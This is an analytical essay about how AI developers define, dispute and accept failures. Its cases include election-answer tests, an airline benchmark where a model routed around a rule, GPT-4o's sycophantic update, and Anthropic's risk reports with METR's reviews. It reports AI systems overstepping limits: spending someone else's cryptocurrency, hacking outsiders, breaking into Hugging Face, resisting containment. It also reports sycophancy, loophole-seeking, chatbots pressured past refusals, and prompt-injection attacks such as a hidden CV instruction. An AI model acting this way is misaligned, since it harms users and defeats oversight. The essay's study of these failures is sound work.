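When States United asked ChatGPT who was running for governor, 88.9 percent of its lists left out at least one declared candidate. Arizona had at least nine declared candidates, and every written answer about that race was incomplete. States United did not count the omissions as errors because the people named were real candidates. That choice is defensible, and the researchers reported the omissions prominently, but a voter who gets a partial list may be misled about who is running.

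Google's zero is also weaker evidence of improvement than ChatGPT's. From about 2 February, Google often replaced its written summaries for election questions with nine words and a list of links. All 79 answers that the researchers collected through one browsing profile took this form. They couldn't give a wrong deadline because they didn't give one at all, whereas ChatGPT went on writing full answers.

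Two later tests used wider definitions of failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study that asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and also judged the answers for bias and choice of sources. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) summarises a test for Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a nonprofit Gardner founded. The test separated answers with an inaccurate or outdated fact from those that could mislead a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline or try to vote on the wrong day.

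| Source | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| States United | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| States United | An incomplete list of candidates for governor (ChatGPT) | 88.9% |
| Bloomberg Government | A factual error in an election answer | Nearly 36% |
| Bloomberg Government | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Gardner | A voting answer that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
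| Gardner | An inaccurate or outdated fact in a voting answer | 13.9% |

The three tests used different questions and chatbots and were run in different months, which explains some of the spread between their results. Within each of the Forum AI and IFPG tests, however, the answers were the same and only the definition of failure changed. A company could choose a flattering figure from this table, or a critic an alarming one, without saying anything false.

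A narrow definition of failure is sometimes the right one. In its August test of foreign propaganda, NPR found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, it counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the story at all. This let NPR hold both to the same standard, but the failure rate leaves out answers that challenged a story poorly.

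### A clever answer that failed

In November 2025 Anthropic disputed how a benchmark scored one of its own model's answers. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* describes the task, which comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark that tests how models act as agents over a long exchange. The model plays an airline's service agent, and a distressed customer wants to move a flight by two days. The airline does not allow changes to basic economy tickets like the customer's, so refusing is the correct response under the benchmark.

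The airline's policy lets any customer change cabin, even one with a basic economy ticket, and lets customers in the higher cabins change their flights. Opus 4.5 therefore planned to upgrade the ticket and then move the flights, at extra cost to the customer. Anthropic writes that the benchmark "technically scored this as a failure" because nobody had anticipated that way of helping. It calls the solution legitimate and says that this kind of "creative problem solving" makes the model feel like a step forward.

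Anthropic has a good case if the written policy is the standard. The policy permits each step, the customer gets the new flight, and the airline gets more money. But the airline may have meant to stop basic economy passengers from changing their flights at all, in which case the model found a loophole in badly drafted rules. The airline is fictional, so only the people who wrote the task can say whether they meant that.

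Anthropic adds that in other contexts "finding clever paths around intended constraints could count as reward hacking". This was not strictly reward hacking, because Opus 4.5 lost the mark by taking the unintended route. But the reasoning could be similar in a harmful case, since a rule blocked what the model was trying to do and it looked for permitted steps to get around the rule. The OpenAI model that spent cryptocurrency from somebody else's wallet also reasoned that it had permission. The two cases differ in whether the person who set the rule or owned the money would have agreed, but "creative" could describe either.

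Correcting the answer key would also affect other models' scores. If the upgrade is legitimate, a model that simply refused missed a way to help the customer and perhaps should not get full marks. Anyone who accepts Anthropic's argument should therefore be willing to re-mark every model's answer.

### Wrong answers for voters

McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) covered the IFPG test for NPR on 2 November, the day before the US midterm elections. The researchers, from the consultancy Dewey Square Group, tested seven products with questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the questions were close to what voters really ask. On questions about how to vote, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration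 deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's story.

NPR also ran its own test. Reporters posed as three New York voters with different politics and asked five chatbots which candidates to choose. All five refused at first. The reporters got past most of the refusals by saying they were in a hurry, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had given lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative voter.

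Microsoft treated the errors as faults to repair, replying that it had "made improvements" to Copilot's election answers. Meta cited the more than $30 billion it had spent on safety and security over a decade, which did not address the errors. SpaceX, which makes the chatbot Grok, did not respond.

OpenAI objected that NPR's experiment "intentionally seeks to elicit a particular response" and does not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The objection is fair if someone uses NPR's result to estimate how often voters receive such lists, but weak if the question is whether the refusal holds under mild pressure, because a tester has to apply pressure to find out. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a policy institute, said that if chatbots have a rule against recommending candidates, "it has to work every time." The objection doesn't apply to questions taken from autocomplete, on which ChatGPT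 was wrong one time in ten.

Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers had done part of their work through an API, an interface for software developers. That would matter most if web search had been off, since a model that relies on its training data is likely to give last year's deadline. Anthropic had warned that Claude won't automatically know about recent developments unless search is on.

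IFPG answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses internally and found them comparable. If so, the missing safeguards do not explain an error rate of one in three. Publishing the paired answers would let outsiders check. In a 2024 Las Vegas Sun article, election testers who had also used developer interfaces acknowledged that these do not always give the same answers as the chatbots' websites. They defended using them, saying that chatbots and other services run on the same underlying systems.

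Anthropic also said that people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent of a sample of its US conversations in September. That figure covers requests for voting advice, not questions about deadlines, so it is irrelevant to the one-in-three figure. Anthropic's election test also measured something different from IFPG's. It used more than 600 prompts about the midterms to see whether Claude would search the web. Searching makes a correct answer more likely, but a model can search and still give the wrong deadline.

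### When correcting a test is legitimate

Tests can contain faults, and a developer that trained its models to satisfy a faulty test would make them worse. Kalai and colleagues note that AI graders sometimes accept long wrong answers to mathematics problems, which rewards bluffing. Some corrections are therefore necessary, but a company that has failed a test has a motive to find fault with it, so it matters how people make them.

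The reason for a correction should hold regardless of who failed. OpenAI has an interest in the scoring its researchers recommend, because that scoring makes one of the company's newer models look much better than an older one. However, the argument that a false answer is worse than an abstention applies to every company's models. The new scoring is also stricter, and gives both OpenAI models negative scores. NASA, by contrast, loosened its definition of a failed blade after the cracks had appeared, when an engine close to the old limit was due to fly.

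A correction should also apply to every result, including those that nobody had a reason to dispute. In the airline task, the benchmark's designers should decide what the policy allows and then re-mark all the models. If a developer alone decides which of its own model's failures were really successes, the model's score will tend to rise whether or not the model has improved.

When the dispute is about facts, someone has to establish them before the definition changes. Anthropic and IFPG could settle most of their disagreement by asking Claude the same questions through both interfaces in the same week. The FAA's conditions for giving credit after a crack had the same purpose, since they allowed a new definition only once engineers understood how cracks grew.

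Finally, the old measure should stay on record beside the new one. IFPG published both 13.9 percent and 5.9 percent, so a reader who thinks only misleading errors matter can use the lower figure and still see the higher one. NASA could likewise have kept reporting cracks as failures under the FAA's definition while it studied whether they were dangerous. Its engineers may meanwhile have found a real repair. They changed the shape of the blades, hardened the surface by blasting it with small pellets, and added insulation against sudden heat. When Feynman wrote, the new blades had not cracked, so they had not failed by either definition.

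## Does reframing make companies readier to release flawed models?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery, but its release process didn't test for it. The case is unusually well documented, and the evidence points to poor tests and too much trust in user approval. There is little sign that anyone had reframed the flattery as a feature.

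### How a flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This timeline comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and fuller of two public accounts.

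Besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as OpenAI acknowledged. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that the model gave a harmful reply to someone pretending to have an eating disorder. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Training explains much of this. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's signals included whether an answer was correct, safe and helpful. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

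Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest reply scores 0.9 on the existing signals and 0.3 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the developer averages the two, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.7 to 0.6, although nobody decided to reward flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that something like this had happened, and that the update's changes, which also involved memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

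Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* records that OpenAI staff stressed different causes. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects". Joanne Jang, the head of model behaviour, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback from users. OpenAI rewrote the system message on Sunday and withdrew the model anyway, so it can't have thought the message was the whole problem.

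Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model through its standard test sets, and the results "generally looked good". It also ran an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get more thumbs-up, so a model that flatters users should do well on such a test.

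OpenAI asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, and the only warning came from some of these testers, who said that this one "felt" slightly off. Nobody had told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the model, and a week later called that decision "the wrong call".

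### Reframing, a gap in testing or commercial pressure?

Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes anyone defending flattery as useful before the launch, and the Model Spec treated it as a fault. The closest thing to reframing is the language OpenAI used for the testers' work. It informally calls their sessions "vibe checks" and referred to their findings as "subjective flags". Findings described this way are easier to overrule than test results. But OpenAI also describes the testers as knowing the Model Spec thoroughly, and there's no evidence that more formal terms would have changed the decision.

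OpenAI did some reframing afterwards. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted that the answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". But it also presented the problem as a side effect of desirable qualities, said that one default personality couldn't suit everyone, and promised users a choice of several. That comes close to treating flattery as a matter of taste, even though a user with a reckless plan may well be the one who picks the flattering personality.

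In its second account, later the same week, OpenAI said that sycophancy could raise safety concerns and should block launches. The programmer Simon Willison had found the first account "relatively thin", but he likened the second to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). Within days, OpenAI was describing the fault as more serious, whereas a company growing more tolerant of such faults would probably have played it down. Public criticism probably contributed to the change.

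A gap in testing is the best-supported explanation, since OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. But it is incomplete, because testers had noticed that something felt wrong. OpenAI could have delayed the update and asked them about it. Instead, it gave more weight to two favourable measurements, neither designed to detect sycophancy, than to the testers' impressions, which were the only check that had detected the problem.

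Commercial pressure is harder to assess. The accounts mention no deadline or rival, but a company would be unlikely to volunteer that it had rushed. Commercial interest could also have influenced the release through the way quality was measured, without anyone ordering a hasty launch. "Being helpful drives adoption," Tim Sanders told Axios. A company that judges quality by users' approval will tend to favour what sells, even if everyone involved sincerely wants a better model.

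OpenAI acknowledged that the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about harm by malicious users. It had used its evaluations of hallucination and deception "more to track overall progress rather than block a launch directly". So in early 2025 OpenAI measured how much its models hallucinated but released them anyway. This is evidence that its standard was low, but not that it had fallen, because OpenAI did not say that hallucination had ever blocked launches.

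### What became of the promise

In the same account, OpenAI promised to "formally consider" hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. It also committed to stopping launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. If it had applied that rule in April, the testers' unease could have been enough to hold back the update.

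OpenAI acknowledged in September 2025 that ChatGPT still hallucinated, so its promise must mean that only too much hallucination stops a release. OpenAI did not say how much is too much or who decides. A company can also formally consider a problem and still release the model.

OpenAI did begin to publish measurements. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included a sycophancy test and the rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA. Outsiders can use published scores to compare models, but they can't tell from them whether a worse score would have stopped the launch. To check that, they would need to know the threshold for launch or see an example of an update that OpenAI held back.

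Stanford researchers found that sycophancy had grown worse across the field, though that doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise. In November 2026 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The spokesperson was responding to fears about far more powerful models and did not mention sycophancy or hallucination.

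### Google's AI Overviews

Google released its AI search summaries more gradually. According to PPC Land, the company offered them as an opt-in experiment from May 2023 and launched them to all US users as AI Overviews a year later. Within days, the summaries had recommended putting glue on pizza and eating a rock a day. Liz Reid, then head of Search, published an explanation on 30 May 2024.

In that explanation, Google's *AI Overviews*, Reid wrote that the summaries "generally don't 'hallucinate'", because they draw on web pages from Google's search results. She gave other reasons for the errors. Hardly anyone had ever asked how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious page dealt with the question, but a software company's website had republished a satirical article about it. The glue came from a discussion forum. In a small number of cases, the system had misread a page. (Reid added that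 many of the screenshots in circulation were fakes, including some of dangerous advice.)

Renaming a fault can lead to a better repair if the new name identifies a cause. By the usual definition, telling someone to eat rocks is a hallucination. Google used a narrower definition, in which the model has to make the statement up. That moved some of the blame to the web, but it was also a useful diagnosis, because if the model was accurately repeating bad pages, the remedy was to change which pages it used. Google reported more than a dozen technical improvements, including limiting satire and user-generated content, better detecting nonsensical questions, and no longer showing summaries for some kinds of query where they weren't helping.

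In the same post, Google said it had found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers only harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden content, so it leaves out harmless falsehoods and is not an error rate. On accuracy, Google said only that AI Overviews were on a par with featured snippets, the extracts it already showed above search results, and it gave no error rate for either.

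Google had tested the feature before launch by trying to break it, running samples of typical queries and using it on a share of real traffic. Such tests inevitably miss some rare questions. If one search in a million is of a dangerous kind, a sample of 100,000 searches has about a 10 percent chance of including one. At a billion searches a day, the same kind of question arrives about a thousand times daily. This is a good reason to widen a release slowly and be able to withdraw it, but it doesn't excuse errors that keep recurring once they are known.

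More recent studies have had mixed results. Google's AI search made no verifiable errors in States United's election test in early 2026, when it often showed links instead of answers, but AI summaries did worse than ordinary search engines in NPR's propaganda test. In both 2024 and 2026, Google's most dependable remedy seems to have been to make the released product abstain more often, by showing fewer summaries on risky subjects.

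### Who has to prove what?

Evidence about a new model is nearly always incomplete, so a company needs a rule for what to do when it isn't sure. It can release the model only if someone shows that it is safe enough, or release it unless someone shows that it is dangerous. Before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers were held to the second rule though they were used to the first. OpenAI's testers were in much the same position in April 2025, since they had only a suspicion to set against the numbers supporting release.

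The choice can be put as a calculation. Let p be the chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw, H the harm from releasing it with that flaw, and D the cost of delaying a sound model. Releasing has an expected cost of pH, and waiting has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Waiting is better when

p > D/(D + H)

If releasing a flawed model would do nine times as much harm as delaying a sound one, the company should wait whenever the chance of a flaw is above 10 percent. If it would do 99 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1 percent. A manager who delays only when a flaw is more likely than not is acting as if the two harms were equal.

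A company can tolerate more doubt about a model when it can undo a mistake. OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o in about a day, which limited the harm but couldn't undo what people had already done on the newer version's advice. If a model's weights are stolen, the company can't roll back the stolen copy.

For severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before a highly capable model is released. But the April 2025 version, published shortly before the GPT-4o update, says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards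 more protective than the other developer's.

The clause has a reasonable justification. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little by withholding its own, and the requirement to announce the change rules out a quiet reclassification. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's model any safer. The clause partly replaces the question of whether the model is safe enough with whether releasing it would leave the world much worse off, which is easier to answer in favour of release. If two companies had such clauses, standards could also fall step by step, even with each company staying a little more careful than its least careful competitor.

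Anthropic has tried to meet the burden of proof in writing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, sets out a chain of claims about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend:

- The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
- The expected harm from the misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
- Severe misalignment that Anthropic has missed, and that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, is very unlikely.
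- If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably or possibly stop it, depending on the kind of misalignment.

The company concluded that the risk was "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's previous rating was "very low".

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as their best guess, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to safeguards or alignment training. They thought the evidence was far from enough to confidently rule out misalignment.

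Limited capability is a good reason to release a model, since its aims matter less if it can't do catastrophic damage. But that reason has to be checked again for each new model as capabilities improve. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its own argument that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on what the models could not yet do. A company that remembered each "low risk" finding but forgot the reason for it would repeat NASA's mistake of treating each safe landing as a precedent.

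Some of the reassuring evidence also came too late to justify the release. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR said it would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. METR (2026) also accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the model posed a very low risk of automating research with catastrophic results, but it thought Anthropic's report had not established this and relied on evidence from after the launch. That evidence is relevant to whether the model should stay on the market, but Anthropic didn't have it when it decided to release the model.

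Outsiders can check only part of this. The October review was "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it made no redactions. METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted from that report most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. This is a legitimate worry, but readers have to rely on METR's account of what the evidence showed.

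METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold can put the burden of proof on the developer only if someone can tell when a model has crossed it.

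### Does public talk reach the release decision?

No public evidence shows that a developer released a flawed model because someone had called the flaw creative, inherent or normal. OpenAI's accounts of GPT-4o and Google's account of AI Overviews contain no such reasoning. Sundar Pichai had called hallucination "expected" a year before AI Overviews launched, and Sam Altman had praised it well before the GPT-4o update, so their remarks could have influenced the releases. Competition could equally well explain both the remarks and the releases, since it gives companies reason to downplay their products' faults and to release early. Altman's remark also concerned a different fault from the one in GPT-4o, which was sycophancy.

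The claim that reframing makes companies readier to release flawed models is plausible but unproven. The missing evidence would be in records of launch reviews, which investigators had for the Challenger disaster. For an AI company, the equivalent would be minutes in which someone answers a bad test result by saying that all models hallucinate.

One episode comes closer to linking reframing with release decisions than the remarks about creativity do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. According to one of them, Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. If the cause is a misconfigured test environment, the company fixes the environment, but if the model has bad goals,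 the company may need to retrain the model or hold it back.

The milder diagnosis might still be partly right, because a badly configured test can give a model access it shouldn't have. But it doesn't explain why the model used that access to hack people. Anthropic later walked back the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled it better. No public evidence connects the letter to the release of a model.

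### Evidence of restraint

Companies have also held models back at some cost. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. Replying to Calvin, Amodei listed the delay of Mythos among Anthropic's costly safety measures, along with strict filters against biological misuse and support for California's SB 53. Mowshowitz agrees that these measures cost Anthropic a good deal, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced it to take several of them.

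The restriction was only a delay. In June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. This is how a developer should handle a problem that blocks a launch. Anthropic did not rename the danger, though whether the safeguard was good enough is a separate question.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos also shows how much a company's response to a failure depends on the kind of failure. Anthropic held the model back because of cyberattacks, which companies and legislators already treat as a catastrophic risk, and not because of its tendency to state falsehoods. A company can be very cautious about weapons and hacking while it releases one model after another that gives voters the wrong deadline, so that caution is weak evidence that it would hold back a model for stating falsehoods.

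Competition limits the restraint too. Calvin's list also includes a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei argues that a company at the frontier can raise standards for the whole industry, which may be true. But anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to release the next model even when the evidence about it is poor, because they see falling behind as a safety risk.

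Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, who said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. They also said these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. People with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

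The article relies on anonymous sources and gives no figure for "many", so it can't show what most staff think. It does show that people who know the models are still sharing warnings, and that at least some of them expect to be overruled. Their doubts seem to be affecting plans, since both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

However, a company that keeps a model unreleased isn't necessarily being cautious. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic already has a more capable "Model 2" that it uses only internally, and a company might do that to save money or to keep an advantage in research. Withholding a model also doesn't keep outsiders safe. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were unreleased and still under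 evaluation.

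## When is accepting a failure sound engineering, and when is it drift?

An AI company that held back every model with a known fault would never release one. Carmakers and drug companies also sell products with known faults, and they can be right to do so. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue that AI laboratories are badly placed to judge which faults are acceptable, because they work under four conditions that preceded earlier disasters.

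- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. Laboratories race one another, the United States and China race too, and people who urge caution have to win the argument against people who urge speed.
- Past success gives false assurance. When a model passes its tests and nothing terrible follows its release, the company takes this as proof that both the model and the tests were sound.
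- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Safety staff, product staff and leaders see different information, and a worrying test result may sit on file without changing any decision.
- Independent oversight is weak. The companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies, and most of the people with the expertise to check them work for the companies.

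Besides Challenger, the paper draws on two disasters. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and part of the reactor melted. For years, operators had worked around small anomalies informally without reporting or analysing them, so their habits had moved far from the written procedures. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 involved software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The software began as a minor aid for rare situations, but Boeing then gave it more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on behalf of the FAA, whose managers overruled FAA engineers when they raised concerns.

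Vaughan found production pressure, reassuring precedents and structural secrecy all at work before the Challenger disaster, and argued that only their combination produced it. This casts doubt on Barkett and colleagues' view that AI laboratories are in a worse position than any of these organisations because mechanisms that "appeared singly" in the past now appear together.

Their evidence about AI companies is also uneven. As evidence of structural secrecy, they cite safety researchers who resigned and said publicly that their employers put products first. Those resignations show serious disagreement, but a leader who hears a warning and overrules it doesn't lack information. They cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to show that the danger is real. The break-in shows that containment failed, but not that anyone had come to regard such failures as normal. Their point about oversight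 is the best supported, since anyone can read the companies' policies and see who enforces them.

### What the comparison with NASA leaves out

Barkett and colleagues admit they have no "smoking gun". The full record of an organisation's drift becomes available only after an accident, when investigators can demand the documents. Until then, the resignations and changes in safety policy fit both a company that is drifting and one that is learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them well, and accept that such cases can't show how often drift ends in failure.

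Failures are also harder to measure in language models. A technician could take out a Shuttle O-ring and measure the erosion in thousandths of an inch. Nobody has a comparable gauge for a language model, and engineers may not even agree that a strange answer is an anomaly. Barkett and colleagues think this heightens the concern, because people can't correct what they can't see. It also makes drift harder to prove. O-ring erosion was a departure from the standard because the Shuttle's designers had allowed none. OpenAI seems to have had no launch-blocking standard for hallucination in early 2025. If so, accepting hallucinations wasn't drift, though having no standard may be just as dangerous as letting one slip.

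The paper also concedes that AI developers know far more about these risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage. AI safety is an established field, and several of the companies publish warnings about their own products, which the paper says is part of the commercial identity of some. But it argues that awareness doesn't help much if the organisation stays the same. Columbia is good evidence for that. By the time of the accident, NASA had had the Presidential Commission's report on Challenger for more than 16 years and Vaughan's book for about seven, yet it had kept flying while foam fell off the tank.

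The Shuttle's basic design stayed the same from flight to flight, but each new AI model is partly a new design, so engineers can learn less from its predecessor's record. But a popular chatbot answers far more questions in a day than the Shuttle made flights in thirty years, so a company can measure common failures, such as wrong dates, very precisely. It learns much less about whether its next, more capable model will do something rare and catastrophic.

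### Learning or drift?

Barkett and colleagues suggest a partial test that doesn't require waiting for an accident, which is to examine how AI companies revise their published safety policies. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information, such as an incident or a bad test result, and its thresholds should become clearer or stricter. A drifting company's revisions should instead follow competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and make the wording more permissive. They propose this test as future research and have not carried it out.

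Some revisions are easy to classify as learning because they follow a failure and make the rules stricter. Within days of withdrawing an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, for example, OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy as a possible reason to block a launch.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a harder case. In April 2025 the company replaced the first version, from December 2023, and added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. At first sight this looks like drift, because a competitor's release triggers the change and the change loosens the requirements. Barkett and colleagues expect "competitive-adjustment provisions" to become more entrenched in a drifting company.

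But a rival's launch can be safety news as well as competitive news, because it changes how much harm OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent. The test's assumption that the two are separate fails in that case.

The timing of revisions doesn't settle the matter either. If rivals launch an important model about once a month, every revision will fall within a month of a launch, whatever prompted the revision. Researchers would have to show that revisions cluster around launches more closely than chance would explain, which is hard to do when each company has made only a few.

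OpenAI's use of the clause would be more informative than its wording. Suppose a rival releases an unsafe system, OpenAI relaxes a safeguard in response, and the rival then repairs its system. If OpenAI relaxed the safeguard because the risk had changed, it should now restore it, but if it did so to keep up with the rival, it would have little reason to.

### Prompt injection, a flaw that may never go away

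Hallucination has become less common as models have improved. Prompt injection, which attackers exploit deliberately, may be more stubborn. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. He compares it with SQL injection, an older problem in which attackers typed text into a web form and a database ran it as a command. Engineers solved that problem by making the database keep commands and data apart.

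A language model has no place for such a barrier, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach it as tokens, and it only predicts the next one. For example, if a recruiter uses a model to score job applications, an applicant can hide a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve them. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in such documents, but this only makes the model less likely to obey them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated".

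OpenAI agreed two weeks later in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

A developer and a security agency both accept that the flaw will last, but Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, argued that same month that the industry was accepting it in the wrong way. In passages quoted by Willison (2025) in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger writes that companies treat unreliable output as if it were reliable and let it trigger actions with real consequences. Because nothing goes wrong most of the time, they relax or drop human oversight, mistaking "the absence of a successful attack" for good security. Willison had worried about this for some time, and wonders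 whether anyone will care until an attack does serious economic harm.

Rehberger's argument is stronger than the comparison with Challenger suggests. Every Shuttle flight put the O-rings under pressure, so each safe return was at least weak evidence that they worked. Reading a million ordinary emails doesn't test an agent's defences. The relevant evidence is how the agent behaves under attack, and attackers change their methods when one stops working.

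OpenAI's post, though not a reply to Rehberger, describes work that counters the charge of complacency. The company trained a model to attack its own browser agent. This attacker can test attacks in a simulation and read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. After it found a new class of attack, OpenAI trained the agent to resist it and released the improved version to all Atlas users. This is far better than waiting for an accident, but OpenAI gave no figure for how often attacks still succeeded afterwards.

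### Limit the system, or warn the user?

David C recommends that designers assume the model can be fooled and limit what it can do. In the worst case, an attacker then has direct use of whatever tools the model controls, so those tools should be restricted by ordinary software, which clever wording cannot override. A discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista produced the simple rule that a model reading something from an outsider should have no more privileges than the outsider has. Under this rule, an agent could summarise a stranger's email but not forward the user's tax records. David C says that if the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

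One objection is that this rule removes much of an agent's usefulness. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the person who proposed one such solution acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents." For example, the rule would forbid an agent from both reading an invoice and paying it.

OpenAI keeps more of the capability and asks users to help manage the risk. It advises them to leave the agent logged out of websites a task doesn't require, give it narrow instructions, and read its requests for confirmation carefully. Those requests also limit what the agent does on its own, since OpenAI designs its agents to ask before certain actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. But they protect only users who notice when something is wrong, and people who approve many harmless requests will probably read the next one less closely.

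The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that the comparison with scams moves responsibility onto users, because people can learn to recognise a scam but only OpenAI can repair its model. The objection is partly fair, since users can't see the hidden text that fools the agent, though they do choose which accounts to expose. The comparison has another weakness. People tolerate card fraud partly because banks often refund the victims, and OpenAI's post doesn't mention refunds.

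Limits on what an agent can do matter even when the model resists most attacks. Suppose training cuts the chance that an attack works from 10 percent to 1 percent. An attacker who tries 100 different attacks still has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. If the agent has no access to the user's bank account, all 100 could succeed without moving any money. The training is still worth doing, partly because it forces attackers to make more failed attempts, which monitoring can detect. But a developer can verify an agent's permissions, and can only estimate its resistance from the attacks that people have thought of so far.

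### Conditions for sound acceptance

The cases in earlier sections suggest five conditions for accepting a known failure. Each case lacked something that would have made accepting the failure safer. The table's last column applies the conditions to prompt injection in Atlas, as OpenAI described it in December 2025.

| Condition | Where it was missing | Prompt injection in Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| People understand the cause | NASA didn't know why the foam came off | Largely met |
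| They state the limits within which they accept it | Thiokol's maximum for erosion assumed that the ring had sealed, and flights went on after one had not | Partly met, since the agent asks before some actions |
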